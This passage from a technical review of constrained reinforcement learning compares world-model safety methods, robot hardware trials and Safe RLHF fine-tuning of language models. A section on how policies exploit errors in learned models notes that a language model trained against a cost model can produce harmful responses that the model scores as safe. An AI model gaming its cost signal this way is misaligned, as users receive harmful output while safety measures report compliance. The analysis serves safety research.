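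CPO and PPO-Lag both learn from fresh episodes and discard them after a few updates, which makes them expensive in real steps.

### Learning from imagined steps

A world model is a neural network that predicts the results of an agent's actions. In the Dreamer family of algorithms, an encoder compresses each image into a short code, and a second network predicts the next code from the current code and the action. Other networks predict the reward and the cost from each code. The agent trains all of these networks on stored experience and can then simulate any number of trajectories without acting in the environment.

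Imagined trajectories are short, because errors accumulate, so a critic estimates the cost after the last imagined step. For $n$ imagined steps, the predicted total cost is

$$\hat J_c=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i\,\hat c_{t+i}+\gamma^n\,\hat V_c(s_{t+n}),$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted cost of a step and $\hat V_c$ is the critic's estimate. The critic matters even if the model is perfect. Huang and colleagues tested a planner that used the true simulator but had no cost critic, and it struggled to stay safe among the moving obstacles of PointButton1. They attribute this to its limited planning horizon.

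One way to enforce the budget is to train the policy on imagined trajectories with a multiplier. SafeDreamer uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic term. If $\Delta$ is the predicted cost minus the budget, the penalty is

$$\lambda\Delta+\frac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2\qquad\text{when }\lambda+\mu\Delta\ge 0,$$

and $\lambda$ then moves to $\lambda+\mu\Delta$. (Otherwise the penalty is a constant and $\lambda$ drops to zero.) An extra unit of cost has a price of $\lambda+\mu\Delta$, so the price responds to a violation immediately instead of waiting for $\lambda$ to catch up. The weight $\mu$ never decreases during training.

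The alternative is to plan before every action. The agent samples many action sequences, predicts the reward and cost of each, and discards those over the cost budget. It keeps the highest-reward sequences from the rest, or the lowest-cost sequences overall if too few are within the budget. It then samples new sequences around the ones it kept and repeats the process. Finally, it executes the first action of the resulting sequence and plans again.

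SafeDreamer's planner scales the cost of the imagined steps up to a full episode. One predicted contact in 15 steps becomes about 67 contacts in a 1,000-step episode, so any 15-step plan with a predicted contact exceeds a cost budget of 25.

### LAMBDA and SafeDreamer

LAMBDA, the algorithm in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022), combines the first Dreamer with a multiplier for each constraint and a Bayesian model that represents uncertainty about the dynamics. It starts from random or previously recorded behaviour, then alternates between acting in the environment and updating the model, the critics, the policy and the multipliers.

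SafeDreamer builds on DreamerV3. Huang and colleagues compared it with LAMBDA and other model-based methods on five tasks with image input, using five runs of 2 million steps (about 2,000 episodes) each. The version that trains its policy on rollouts from its world model earned about as much reward as LAMBDA at 94.3% lower cost. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer matched the reward of unconstrained Dreamer.

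A robot that never moves from its safe starting position also avoids contact in most tasks, so low cost alone doesn't show that a method works well. In the same comparison, Safe SLAC, another model-based method, could not reduce its cost below a certain level, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its inaccurate world model. In their own ablations, the size of the latent code and the training signal for reconstructing images strongly affected how far cost fell, presumably because small hazards are easily lost when images are compressed.

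On PointButton1, where the agent has to anticipate moving obstacles, planning with the model before each action earned more reward than using the model to train a policy. On PointPush1, only the trained policy found the best strategy, which is to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box. The planner probably considered too few action sequences, over too short a horizon, to discover such a precise manoeuvre.

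### ActSafe

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) combines a safety guarantee with benchmark results. Its theorem covers continuous states and actions. The theorem assumes that the next state is an unknown smooth function of the current state and action, plus Gaussian noise, and that the agent is given the reward and cost functions and an initial set of safe policies.

The agent models the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that returns a prediction and an error bar for every input. For each policy, it computes the lowest expected utility under any dynamics within the error bars. It may add a policy $\pi$ to its safe set if some policy $\pi'$ already in the set satisfies

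$$V_u^{\rm low}(\pi')-D(\pi,\pi')\ \ge\ b,$$

where $D$ grows with the difference between the actions of the two policies. If the worst case for a known policy leaves some margin, slightly different policies are therefore safe too.

DOPE and similar algorithms for finite problems use a reward bonus to make the agent explore. ActSafe instead ignores reward for a fixed number of episodes and runs the safe policy expected to visit the most uncertain states and actions. As the error bars shrink, the worst cases improve and the safe set grows. The agent then maximises reward. An agent that pursued reward from the start might never test the policies at the edge of the safe set, and the best policy may lie beyond them.

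With high probability, every episode's policy meets the constraint in expectation. The number $n$ of exploration episodes has to satisfy a condition of the form

$$\frac{n}{\Gamma_n\,\beta_n^4}\ \ge\ \text{constant}\times\frac{(m+1)\,H^6}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\beta_n$ scales the error bars, $\Gamma_n$ measures how much $n$ episodes can reveal about the dynamics, and $m$ is the number of times the set expands. $\Gamma_n$ takes the place of the number of states. The final policy is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best one that the agent can reach in $m$ expansions, which may be far from the best feasible policy. For episodes of 1,000 steps and a permitted error of 100, $H^6/\varepsilon^2$ is $10^{14}$.

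The first experiments follow the theory closely. On a pendulum and a cart with a pole, the agent explored for ten episodes and then used its model to plan a swing-up. ActSafe incurred no cost during exploration. A version that planned with the average prediction and ignored the model's uncertainty was unsafe, as was an exploration method without a constraint, but both achieved a higher final reward than the more cautious ActSafe.

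For image tasks, an ensemble of Dreamer-style networks replaces the Gaussian process, and the highest predicted cost in the ensemble must stay within the budget. The theorem no longer applies because it requires the true dynamics to lie in the set of plausible models, and here that set consists of a few networks, none of which will be exactly right.

The comparison of ActSafe with LAMBDA, SafeDreamer and CPO used the Point robot and ten random seeds. Every method first ran for 200,000 warm-up steps in which nothing enforced the constraint. After warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than the others on all tasks and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. Warm-up is under 5% of the data but amounts to 200 episodes, so an agent with an average cost of 50 per episode would incur 10,000 units of cost before the comparison begins.

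As and colleagues also made three tasks harder by removing the reward signals that guide the robot towards its goal. On these tasks, ActSafe did far better than an agent that pursued the sparse reward from the start, and it violated the constraint only once, in one of the tasks. On a cart-pole task with sparse reward, uniformly random exploration was unsafe and still produced a worse model than ActSafe's directed exploration.

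### Plans that have to beat the policy

Latyshev and colleagues study a problem with planners that use a fixed cost limit. Early in training the policy is unsafe, so the cost critic predicts high costs for nearly every plan. If the limit is low, almost no plan meets it and the agent hardly explores. A high limit lets the agent learn, but real violations rise steeply. Dropping the critic and counting only costs in the next three steps doesn't solve the problem, because a limit of one contact per three-step plan permits about 70 contacts in 200 steps.

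The SPOWL algorithm compares each plan with the agent's own policy. It simulates several trajectories of the policy, averages their predicted reward and cost, and requires the plan to do at least as well on both. Before acting, the agent also checks that the critics' estimates of reward and cost are no worse for the plan's first action than for the policy's action. Otherwise, it follows the policy. More than 60% of its actions came from plans. The world model predicts codes, rewards and costs but does not reconstruct observations. Adding reconstruction reduced reward without improving safety.

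The table gives return and cost after 5 million steps with sensor readings as input. SPOWL builds on the planning method TD-MPC2, which ignores cost. CPO and PPO-Lag had a budget of 25.

| Task | TD-MPC2 | CPO | PPO-Lag | SafeDreamer | SPOWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 19.2 / 31.0 | 14.5 / 19.7 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 |
| PointGoal2 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 3.2 / 26.1 | 2.0 / 33.7 | 5.2 / 0 | 13.7 / 4.8 |
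| PointPush1 | 20.8 / 34.2 | 2.4 / 25.5 | 4.4 / 24.2 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 18.7 / 1.8 |
| PointButton1 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 1.3 / 22.8 | 3.7 / 33.6 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 21.6 / 25.6 | 18.4 / 30.5 | 6.6 / 0 | 31.3 / 1.0 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 21.8 | 1.1 / 0 | 19.0 / 0.3 |

On PointGoal1, SPOWL kept 98% of the unconstrained return at 3% of the cost. The constraint reduced return much more on PointButton1, where SPOWL kept only 30%.

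These results are for the final policy. Over all of training on PointGoal2, SPOWL's cost rate was 28 per 1,000 steps, for a total cost of about 140,000. Its cost rate averaged more than 25 per 1,000 steps during training on four of the study's seven tasks. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge the early violations and leave them to future work.

SafeDreamer looks much weaker here than in its own paper, which may be partly because most of the original tests used images as input. On AntGoal1, which the table leaves out, SafeDreamer couldn't start collecting data because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps, and episodes in this task can be shorter. Its near-zero return there reflects an incompatibility with the task rather than a failure to learn. Latyshev and colleagues write that model-free methods learned on the Doggo and Ant tasks, but all the model-free methods they tested have a return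 of zero on DoggoGoal1, and the best return among them on AntGoal1 is 5.1, compared with 38.9 for SPOWL. They give a spread for each result but don't state in the main text how many runs it covers.

### Training a robot policy inside a video model

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies these ideas to a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The tasks come from SafeLIBERO, in which a simulated arm must, for example, put a bowl on a plate without touching an obstacle. Each of the two levels has 16 tasks. The obstacle is near the target object in Level I and along the path of motion in Level II.

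The world model is a video generator with 14 billion parameters. For each group of four tasks, the team adapted it using 1,500 recorded trajectories, half of which contained collisions. It generates eight future frames from an image and the next eight movements. A classifier detects from each frame whether the task has succeeded, and a small network predicts the probability of contact at each step.

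For each starting scene, the policy imagines 16 trajectories. A trajectory's reward $r$ is its average success score, and its cost $c$ is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. Training favours trajectories with a high value of

$$\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma_r}-\eta\,\frac{c-\bar c}{\sigma_c},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\bar c$ are the averages over the group and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_c$ the standard deviations. The multiplier $\eta$ rises when the average cost exceeds 0.2 and falls otherwise.

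This resembles the ordinary Lagrangian, but the multiplier on cost varies between scenes. Multiplying the expression by $\sigma_r$ shows that the multiplier is $\eta\sigma_r/\sigma_c$. With $\eta=0.2$ and $\sigma_r=0.1$, it is 2 in a scene where the imagined costs differ by about 0.01 and 0.1 in a scene where they differ by about 0.2. The duality results for a single multiplier therefore don't carry over directly.

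All methods in the comparison start from the same policy, trained on collision-free demonstrations. Safe success means completing the task without touching the obstacle. SafeVLA is a model-free constrained method, WMPO uses a world model but no constraint, and AEGIS filters out dangerous movements as the robot acts.

| | Task success, Level I | Safe success, Level I | Safe success, Level II |
|---|---|---|---|
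| Starting policy | 52.1% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| AEGIS | 32.4% | 28.5% | 30.5% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| WMPO | 60.6% | 44.9% | 46.1% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 49.6% |

The results for single tasks are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 episodes per task and 800 per level. A difference between two methods would then have a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. SafeDojo's lead of 8.25 points over SafeVLA on Level I is more than three times that. Its lead on Level II, where none of the methods had trained, corresponds to one episode out of 800. This standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, and *SafeDojo* doesn't report the number of seeds.

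Most of the gain on Level I comes from completing more tasks. Averaged over the tasks, SafeDojo avoided collisions in 73% of episodes and SafeVLA in 71%. AEGIS avoided them in 82% but finished only a third of its tasks. On Level II, SafeVLA avoided collisions in 76% of episodes and SafeDojo in 74%.

SafeDojo's clearer advantage is that it needs less unsafe experience than SafeVLA. It learned from 750 recorded collision trajectories per group of tasks and added none during policy training, whereas SafeVLA used 4,282 unsafe trajectories on one group. SafeDojo's approach takes substantial computation in exchange, since policy training used 32 high-end processors. SafeDojo also tested the policies on a physical arm.

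Safe success depended heavily on the starting value of the multiplier $\eta$. On one task, it was 38% when $\eta$ started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, which gave $\eta$ little time to adapt away from its starting value. When the imagined cost is 0.1 below its limit, for example, each update lowers $\eta$ by just 0.005. SafeDojo uses a starting value of 0.2. The task used for this test is also one of the 16 in the main results, which may slightly inflate SafeDojo's results there.

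### How a policy exploits its model

An agent that optimises against a learned model tends to exploit the model's errors. Suppose the cost budget is 25 and a planner considers 100 plans, each with a true cost of 30. If its cost predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5, about 16 of the plans will appear to be within budget. The planner executes one of these and incurs the true cost of 30. If risky shortcuts earn more reward, the planner will prefer those whose danger the model underestimates.

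Training a policy on imagined trajectories has the same effect, because each update moves the policy towards actions that look high in reward and low in constraint cost. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a robot whose internal state loses track of a hidden obstacle. The model predicts a clear path, and the planner chooses it.

Model errors compound over long trajectories. Suppose each step adds 1 cm of error to the robot's predicted position and enlarges the existing error by 10%. The error is then 3 cm after three steps and 32 cm after 15. Costs are also harder to learn than rewards when contacts are rare. Latyshev and colleagues found that their model learned costs more slowly because safe steps far outnumbered unsafe ones, and that its early predictions of short-term cost were too low.

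An agent that keeps acting in the environment eventually corrects such mistakes. It takes the path that looked clear, hits the obstacle and adds the collision to its data, so correcting the model involves a real violation. SafeDojo's world model never gets this correction because it learns from a fixed set of recordings. At the end of training on the task used for the ablations, the average imagined cost was 0.10, half the permitted level, yet the policy touched the obstacle in 28% of test episodes. The two numbers measure different things, but if each of those collisions lasted at least 16 steps, the same average computed from real contacts would be 0.28, which is over the limit. *SafeDojo* warns that meeting the imagined budget doesn't establish that the real constraint holds.

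Other evidence is less direct. For example, ActSafe violated the constraint on the pendulum and the cart when run without its error bars. This shows that caution reduces real cost, but not how much imagined and real cost diverge during training.

### Ensembles, short rollouts and recovery

An ensemble helps only if the algorithm combines its predictions pessimistically. Many methods train several reward critics and use the lowest estimate to avoid overestimating reward. Latyshev and colleagues applied the same rule to cost and got dangerous constraint violations, because the lowest cost estimate is the most optimistic one. With five independent estimates whose errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the lowest is on average 1.2 below the true cost.

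SPOWL uses the average cost estimate because using the highest made the agent overestimate cost and perform worse. ActSafe, however, uses the highest prediction, apparently with good results. One likely reason for the difference is that SPOWL's critics learn from their own earlier estimates, so taking the maximum at every update inflates values that are already too high.

An ensemble also detects an error only when its members disagree. If none of the networks was trained on a certain kind of obstacle, they may all confidently predict a clear path.

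Shorter rollouts limit accumulated error. SPOWL plans only three steps ahead and uses its critics to estimate what follows. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) roll out the model for a random number of steps and check only the final state for safety. On average this covers the whole trajectory, and training was more stable than when they summed the costs of all imagined steps. However, choosing the number of steps at random doesn't correct a biased model, and one dangerous state among twenty gets only a twentieth of the weight.

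With a recovery policy, safety depends less on the learned policy being right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simple backup controller that can keep the system inside a known safe region indefinitely. Before each action, a Gaussian process predicts the probability that the backup could still return the system to that region within a fixed number of steps without leaving the permitted states. If this probability is too low, the backup takes over.

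The guarantee adds up the risk of each step, so keeping the total risk below 1% over 1,000 steps means allowing each check a failure probability of 0.001%. The guarantee covers every state along a run, not only an expected total. But the designer must supply the backup controller and its safe region, which is a stronger requirement than supplying a safe baseline policy, and the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates must be accurate.

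### Agreement with the theorems and gaps between them

The benchmarks support the idea that learning a model reduces the number of real samples needed. After 5 million steps, SPOWL had a higher return and a lower cost than CPO and PPO-Lag on every Point and Car task. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the model, because SPOWL also reuses old data and plans before acting, while CPO and PPO-Lag do neither. CVPO, a model-free method that reuses old data, matched SPOWL's return on PointButton1, but its cost was 54, compared with 5 for SPOWL. For finite problems with a simulator, the best proven rates for model-based and model-free methods differ only by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and nobody has shown that this gap is necessary. The large differences in these tables therefore don't follow from the theorems.

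The finite theory explains why a near-zero budget is so difficult. Utility can't exceed 1,000 per episode, so with a budget of 25 the Slater constant $\zeta$ is at most 25, a value that a robot standing still in a static task nearly attains. With a budget of 2, $\zeta$ is at most 2, and strict feasibility would require about 156 times as much data as with a budget of 25. Latyshev and colleagues also ran PPO-Lag with a budget of 2, and after 5 million steps its cost on the Point and Car tasks was still between 7.5 and 44. On three of these tasks, the cost was higher than with the budget of 25.

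In most applications nobody knows $\zeta$. Even in the Button tasks, a moving obstacle might hit a robot that stands still. The image-based algorithms don't take $\zeta$ as an input, and their designers tune penalties and starting multipliers by trial and error.

The bounds for finite problems are also not useful for images. SafeDojo's policy takes as input 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, or nearly 200,000 numbers, so a sample bound proportional to the number of possible images is too large to be useful. ActSafe's theorem does not rely on counting states, but it applies only to the Gaussian process version of ActSafe.

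These theorems also don't guarantee that training a neural network will converge to a good feasible policy. Paternain and colleagues' result on neural networks concerns the best policy that a network can represent, which gradient descent may not find. If a run ends with a cost of 40, the designer can't determine from the theory whether the budget was out of reach, the model was wrong or training stopped too early.

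## Trials on robots and language models

A failed attempt on a physical robot can break something, so in most trials under a cost budget, researchers train the policy in simulation and use the hardware only to test it. A small race car at ETH Zurich is an exception. As in the benchmark results, costs are given as published, and any cost above the budget is a shortfall in utility.

### A race car that learns on the track

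In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) trained a remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The agent sets steering and throttle 60 times a second. Each step in which the car touches a tyre has a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, and each step outside the arena has a cost of 1. The expected discounted sum of these costs must stay within a budget $d$.

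Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a cautious policy trained in a simulator. Before each step it checks whether

$$C_{<t}+\gamma^t\,\hat Q(s_t,a_t)<d,$$

where $C_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far in this episode and $\hat Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action $a_t$ and then following the cautious policy. If the condition holds, the car takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy chooses. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the car may take an action whose discounted future cost is 3 but not one whose future cost is 5.

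An ensemble of neural networks predicts the car's movements, and $\hat Q$ includes a penalty wherever the networks disagree. The agent trains its new policy on imagined drives that end whenever the check would switch to the cautious policy. When a drive ends this way, its final reward is a low estimate of what the cautious policy would earn from that point. This makes the problem unconstrained, so SOOPER needs no multiplier, and the agent learns to avoid triggering the cautious policy when it can earn more without it.

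SOOPER requires more of its cautious policy than DOPE requires of a safe baseline. A policy that drives slowly around the tyres is safe from the starting line, but it may be unable to stop a car already heading for a tyre at full speed. The proof therefore assumes that, from every state, the cautious policy's expected cost is no higher than the optimal policy's.

Wendl and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds. Average cost stayed within the budget throughout learning, and the final reward was about twice that of the cautious policy. In a second experiment, they trained the cautious policy on 25,000 recorded real steps, about ten minutes of data, and SOOPER again improved on it while staying within the budget.

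This is direct evidence that an agent can learn a model on a real machine while meeting an expected-cost budget. It doesn't show that the model was necessary, because the comparisons with other learning algorithms took place in simulation. The results are also averaged over five runs, so one run could have been bad even if the average was good.

### Policies that reach the machine after training

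*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained policies entirely in simulation for the same kind of car and for a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The simulator runs 5 million steps in under an hour on one graphics card. At 60 steps a second, a real car would need 23 hours of continuous driving to complete as many steps, and it would crash early in training.

A simulator never matches the real machine exactly. A common remedy, domain randomisation, trains one policy on many simulated versions of the machine that differ in properties such as mass and motor strength. But the budget then applies to the average cost over all versions. A policy with a cost of 5 on half of the simulated cars and 35 on the others averages 20, which meets a budget of 25, but its cost would still be 35 on a real car that resembles the second half. In a simulated test, widening the range of throttle settings didn't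 make domain randomisation safe.

SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost of each step:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\kappa\,v(s,a),$$

where $v$ is the variance of the next state across simulated versions and $\kappa$ is a weight. If the penalty is large enough to cover the effect of the simulator's errors on future cost, a policy that meets the budget in simulation also meets it on the machine. DOPE likewise penalises uncertainty, but its penalty shrinks as the agent collects data. SPiDR collects no real data during training, so its penalty depends on how widely the designer varies the simulator.

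A step on the Go1 has a cost of 1 if any joint is in the outermost 25% of its range, where the legs can collide. As and colleagues ran ten trials per policy on the Go1 and five on the car. SPiDR stayed within the cost budget on both machines. Domain randomisation stayed within it in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines. SPiDR completed every Go1 trial without falling, while RAMU, another robust method, succeeded in only 12%.

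A simpler idea is to train in simulation with a smaller budget. On the car, this lowered the real cost but not enough, even with a simulated budget of zero. The primal-dual solver didn't find a policy that met the zero budget, which leaves no margin ($\zeta=0$).

The need to tune the weight $\kappa$ weakens the claim that SPiDR works without real data. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value and lowering it on the machine until the real cost approaches the budget. The first deployment is therefore safe only if the designer's initial guess is large enough, and the final policy's reward depends on the later real trials.

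Other hardware work has a looser connection to the theory:

- *PPO-EAL* (2026) trains a policy in simulation and transfers it unchanged to a physical gear-assembly task. It limits the average rate at which the robot violates physical limits such as a maximum contact force. Such a rate counts an excess of 1 newton the same as an excess of 100.
- *FOSP* (2024) fine-tunes a policy with a world model and includes experiments on real robots. The policy performed poorly when something blocked the camera's view, and the method needs a large dataset that includes unsafe behaviour.
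- *SLAC* (2025), which is unrelated to the benchmark method Safe SLAC, learns on a real robot but has no budget. During pre-training in simulation, it subtracts penalties for collisions, excessive force and abrupt movements from the reward. This is like fixing $\lambda$ in advance, so the designer doesn't choose how much cost is acceptable.

### Arms that follow written instructions

*SafeDojo*, which trains a vision-language-action policy inside a video model, also includes a test on real robots. Franka arms had to carry out five tasks, such as putting bread into a toaster, with a box in the way. The policies first adapted to the real arms using 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, and all the unsafe examples came from simulation.

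Each method had ten trials per task. WoVR, like WMPO, uses a world model without a safety constraint.

| | Tasks completed, of 50 | Completed without contact | Share of completions without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| AEGIS | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| SafeVLA | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| WMPO | 26 | 9 | 35% |
| WoVR | 33 | 11 | 33% |
| SafeDojo | 38 | 35 | 92% |

The constraint appears to make a large difference. WoVR completed almost as many tasks as SafeDojo but touched the box in two thirds of them. The two constrained learners, SafeVLA and SafeDojo, had nearly the same share of contact-free completions, so SafeDojo's advantage over SafeVLA comes from completing more tasks, as it did in simulation.

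Failed trials may also have involved contact, so these figures don't give the total number of collisions. SafeDojo had 3 completions with contact and 12 failures, so between 6% and 30% of its trials involved contact. The budget limited a predicted contact score in imagined videos, so the physical trials can't show whether the policy met it.

There is little evidence so far that updating SafeDojo's multiplier during training helped. In one simulated task, the safe success rate was 46% with a fixed multiplier and 48% with an updated one. If each result comes from 50 episodes, the difference is one episode.

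### Constrained fine-tuning of language models

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of constraint to language models in *Safe RLHF*. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a reward model on people's preferences between responses and then trains the language model to score well on it. Each preference combines judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. A refusal to explain how to make a weapon is unhelpful but harmless, so annotators who weigh the two differently will disagree about it.

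Safe RLHF asks annotators about helpfulness and harm separately and trains two models. A reward model $R(x,y)$ scores how helpful response $y$ is to prompt $x$. A cost model $C(x,y)$ scores harm. Its training uses both comparisons between responses and a label for each one, so that harmful responses tend to score above zero and harmless ones below. With utility equal to $-C$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\big[-C(x,y)\big]\ge b .$$

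The language model trains on $R-\lambda C$, and primal-dual updates adjust $\lambda$ during training.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B. The share of harmful responses to their test prompts fell from about 53% to about 2.5%, and the responses also became more helpful. The team also collected new annotations between rounds, including for prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, so not all of the improvement is due to the multiplier.

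In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) penalise harm on each prompt separately, so a very safe response to one prompt can't make up for a harmful response to another. They report better safety than methods that constrain average harm.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address statistical error in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train a model with a stricter constraint than required, then test it on separate data. The model passes only if an upper confidence bound on its expected cost is within the limit. They report that the method produced safe models with high probability when tested on three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

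A simple version of such a test counts harmful responses to 1,000 prompts and passes the model if the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful responses is below a limit, say 2%. A model with 10 harmful responses passes because its upper bound is about 1.7%. With 15, the upper bound is about 2.3%, so the model fails even though its observed rate is only 1.5%.

### Why text needs no transition model

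A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text with the token added. The transition probabilities are therefore known exactly. Only the reward and cost scores are unknown, as in the setting that Zheng and Ratliff studied.

There is little reason to learn a transition model for a language model, because it can generate as many responses as the available compute allows and can restart from any point in a text, which is the access that the simulator theorems assume. Human judgement is scarce, so the natural measure of sample complexity is the number of annotated responses.

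The finite-state algorithms are impractical here even though the transitions are known, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. If the scores apply only to complete responses, one can treat the whole response as a single action. The problem then has one step, like the choice among ready-made controllers, but far more actions.

A transition model becomes relevant again when something outside the language model responds. In a conversation, the next state includes the user's reply. For an agent that browses the web or runs programs, the next state includes whatever the website or program returns. An unsafe action by such an agent can have consequences before any human sees the action.

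A policy trained against a learned cost model can end up producing harmful responses that the cost model scores as safe, just as a robot's planner can choose a path that is clear in its world model but blocked in reality. New annotations can correct the cost model's errors in the next round, but only if annotators see the misscored responses.

### What the choice of constraint decides

A robot's designer has to decide which events may happen occasionally. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) separates hard constraints from soft ones in simulated tests of a legged robot. Falls, excessive impact forces and contact by any body part other than the feet are hard violations. None occurred in 5,000 episodes, so at 95% confidence their true rate is below about 0.06% of episodes under the same conditions.

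Soft constraints cover quantities such as knee torque and how far joints move from their normal positions. Training without them raised the share of time the policy exceeded the torque limit from 0.006% to 13.92%, and the joint limit from 6.45% to 38.60%. The constrained policy's 6.45% may be acceptable for posture, but tolerating falls at a similar rate could end a mission.

For language models, a constraint can limit either the average cost score or the share of harmful responses. Suppose a model gives ten responses, seven with a cost score of −3 and three with a score of 6. The average is −0.3, which meets a limit of zero. Yet if the scores follow the logistic form used in training, annotators would call each of the three high-scoring responses harmful with a probability of about 99.8%, so the model would fail a 5% limit on the share of harmful responses. The per-prompt penalty of Peng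 and colleagues would also count the three responses in full, much as positive-part violation ignores surpluses.

The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If a model responds harmfully to 40% of malicious prompts and to no others, 2% of its responses are harmful when 5% of prompts are malicious, and 20% are harmful when half are. The same model can therefore meet its limit during training and exceed it in use if a larger share of prompts is malicious.

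### Which assumptions held

| | SOOPER, car | SPiDR, car and Go1 | SafeDojo, arms | Safe RLHF, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resets between episodes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same dynamics in training and use | Roughly | No | No | Yes, but prompts may differ |
| Correct cost signal | Measured | Measured | Predicted | Predicted |
| Known margin | No | No | No | No |
| Harm may be averaged | For light contacts | For brief joint excursions | Doubtful | For minor harms only |

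Resets were the easiest condition to meet, since each robot trial starts from a prepared position and each language model response starts from a new prompt. A robot in continuous use is not reset, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets to future work.

The car's dynamics did not fully match the theory either. Because of delays in the controls and position measurements, the next state can depend on earlier actions, which violates the Markov assumption unless the state includes those actions. SOOPER's theorem also assumes that Gaussian noise is added to the next state. In simulation, the algorithm stayed within budget when the noise instead disturbed the actions by up to a quarter of their maximum size.

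Cost measurements were most reliable where designers chose a quantity the machine could observe directly. For this reason, As and colleagues used joint angles on the Go1. SafeDojo instead has to predict contact from imagined scenes. On held-out data, its predictor ranked a step with contact above one without 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the group of tasks. This measures only the ranking, so the predicted probabilities could still be too low overall.

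The strict guarantees that take the margin $\zeta$ as an input don't apply to any of these trials, because none of the designers knew $\zeta$. SOOPER relies instead on a cautious policy, SPiDR on a penalty weight tuned on the machine, and SafeDojo on a starting multiplier chosen by experiment.

Whether harm can acceptably be averaged depends on how the cost is defined as well as on the task. For the race car, hitting a tyre at twice the speed incurs four times the cost per step, so light contacts use less of the budget than crashes. But the budget limits only the expected cost, and *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) notes that this allows occasional episodes far over the budget. For the robot arms, *SafeDojo* warns that a single collision can cause irreversible damage.

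None of the works discussed here reports a field trial in wireless networks, power grids or anaesthesia, which are among the applications that motivate the theory. None of the hardware trials uses the finite-state algorithms with the sharpest guarantees, such as DOPE+. The language model results come from test prompts, not from measurements of harm to users of a deployed product.
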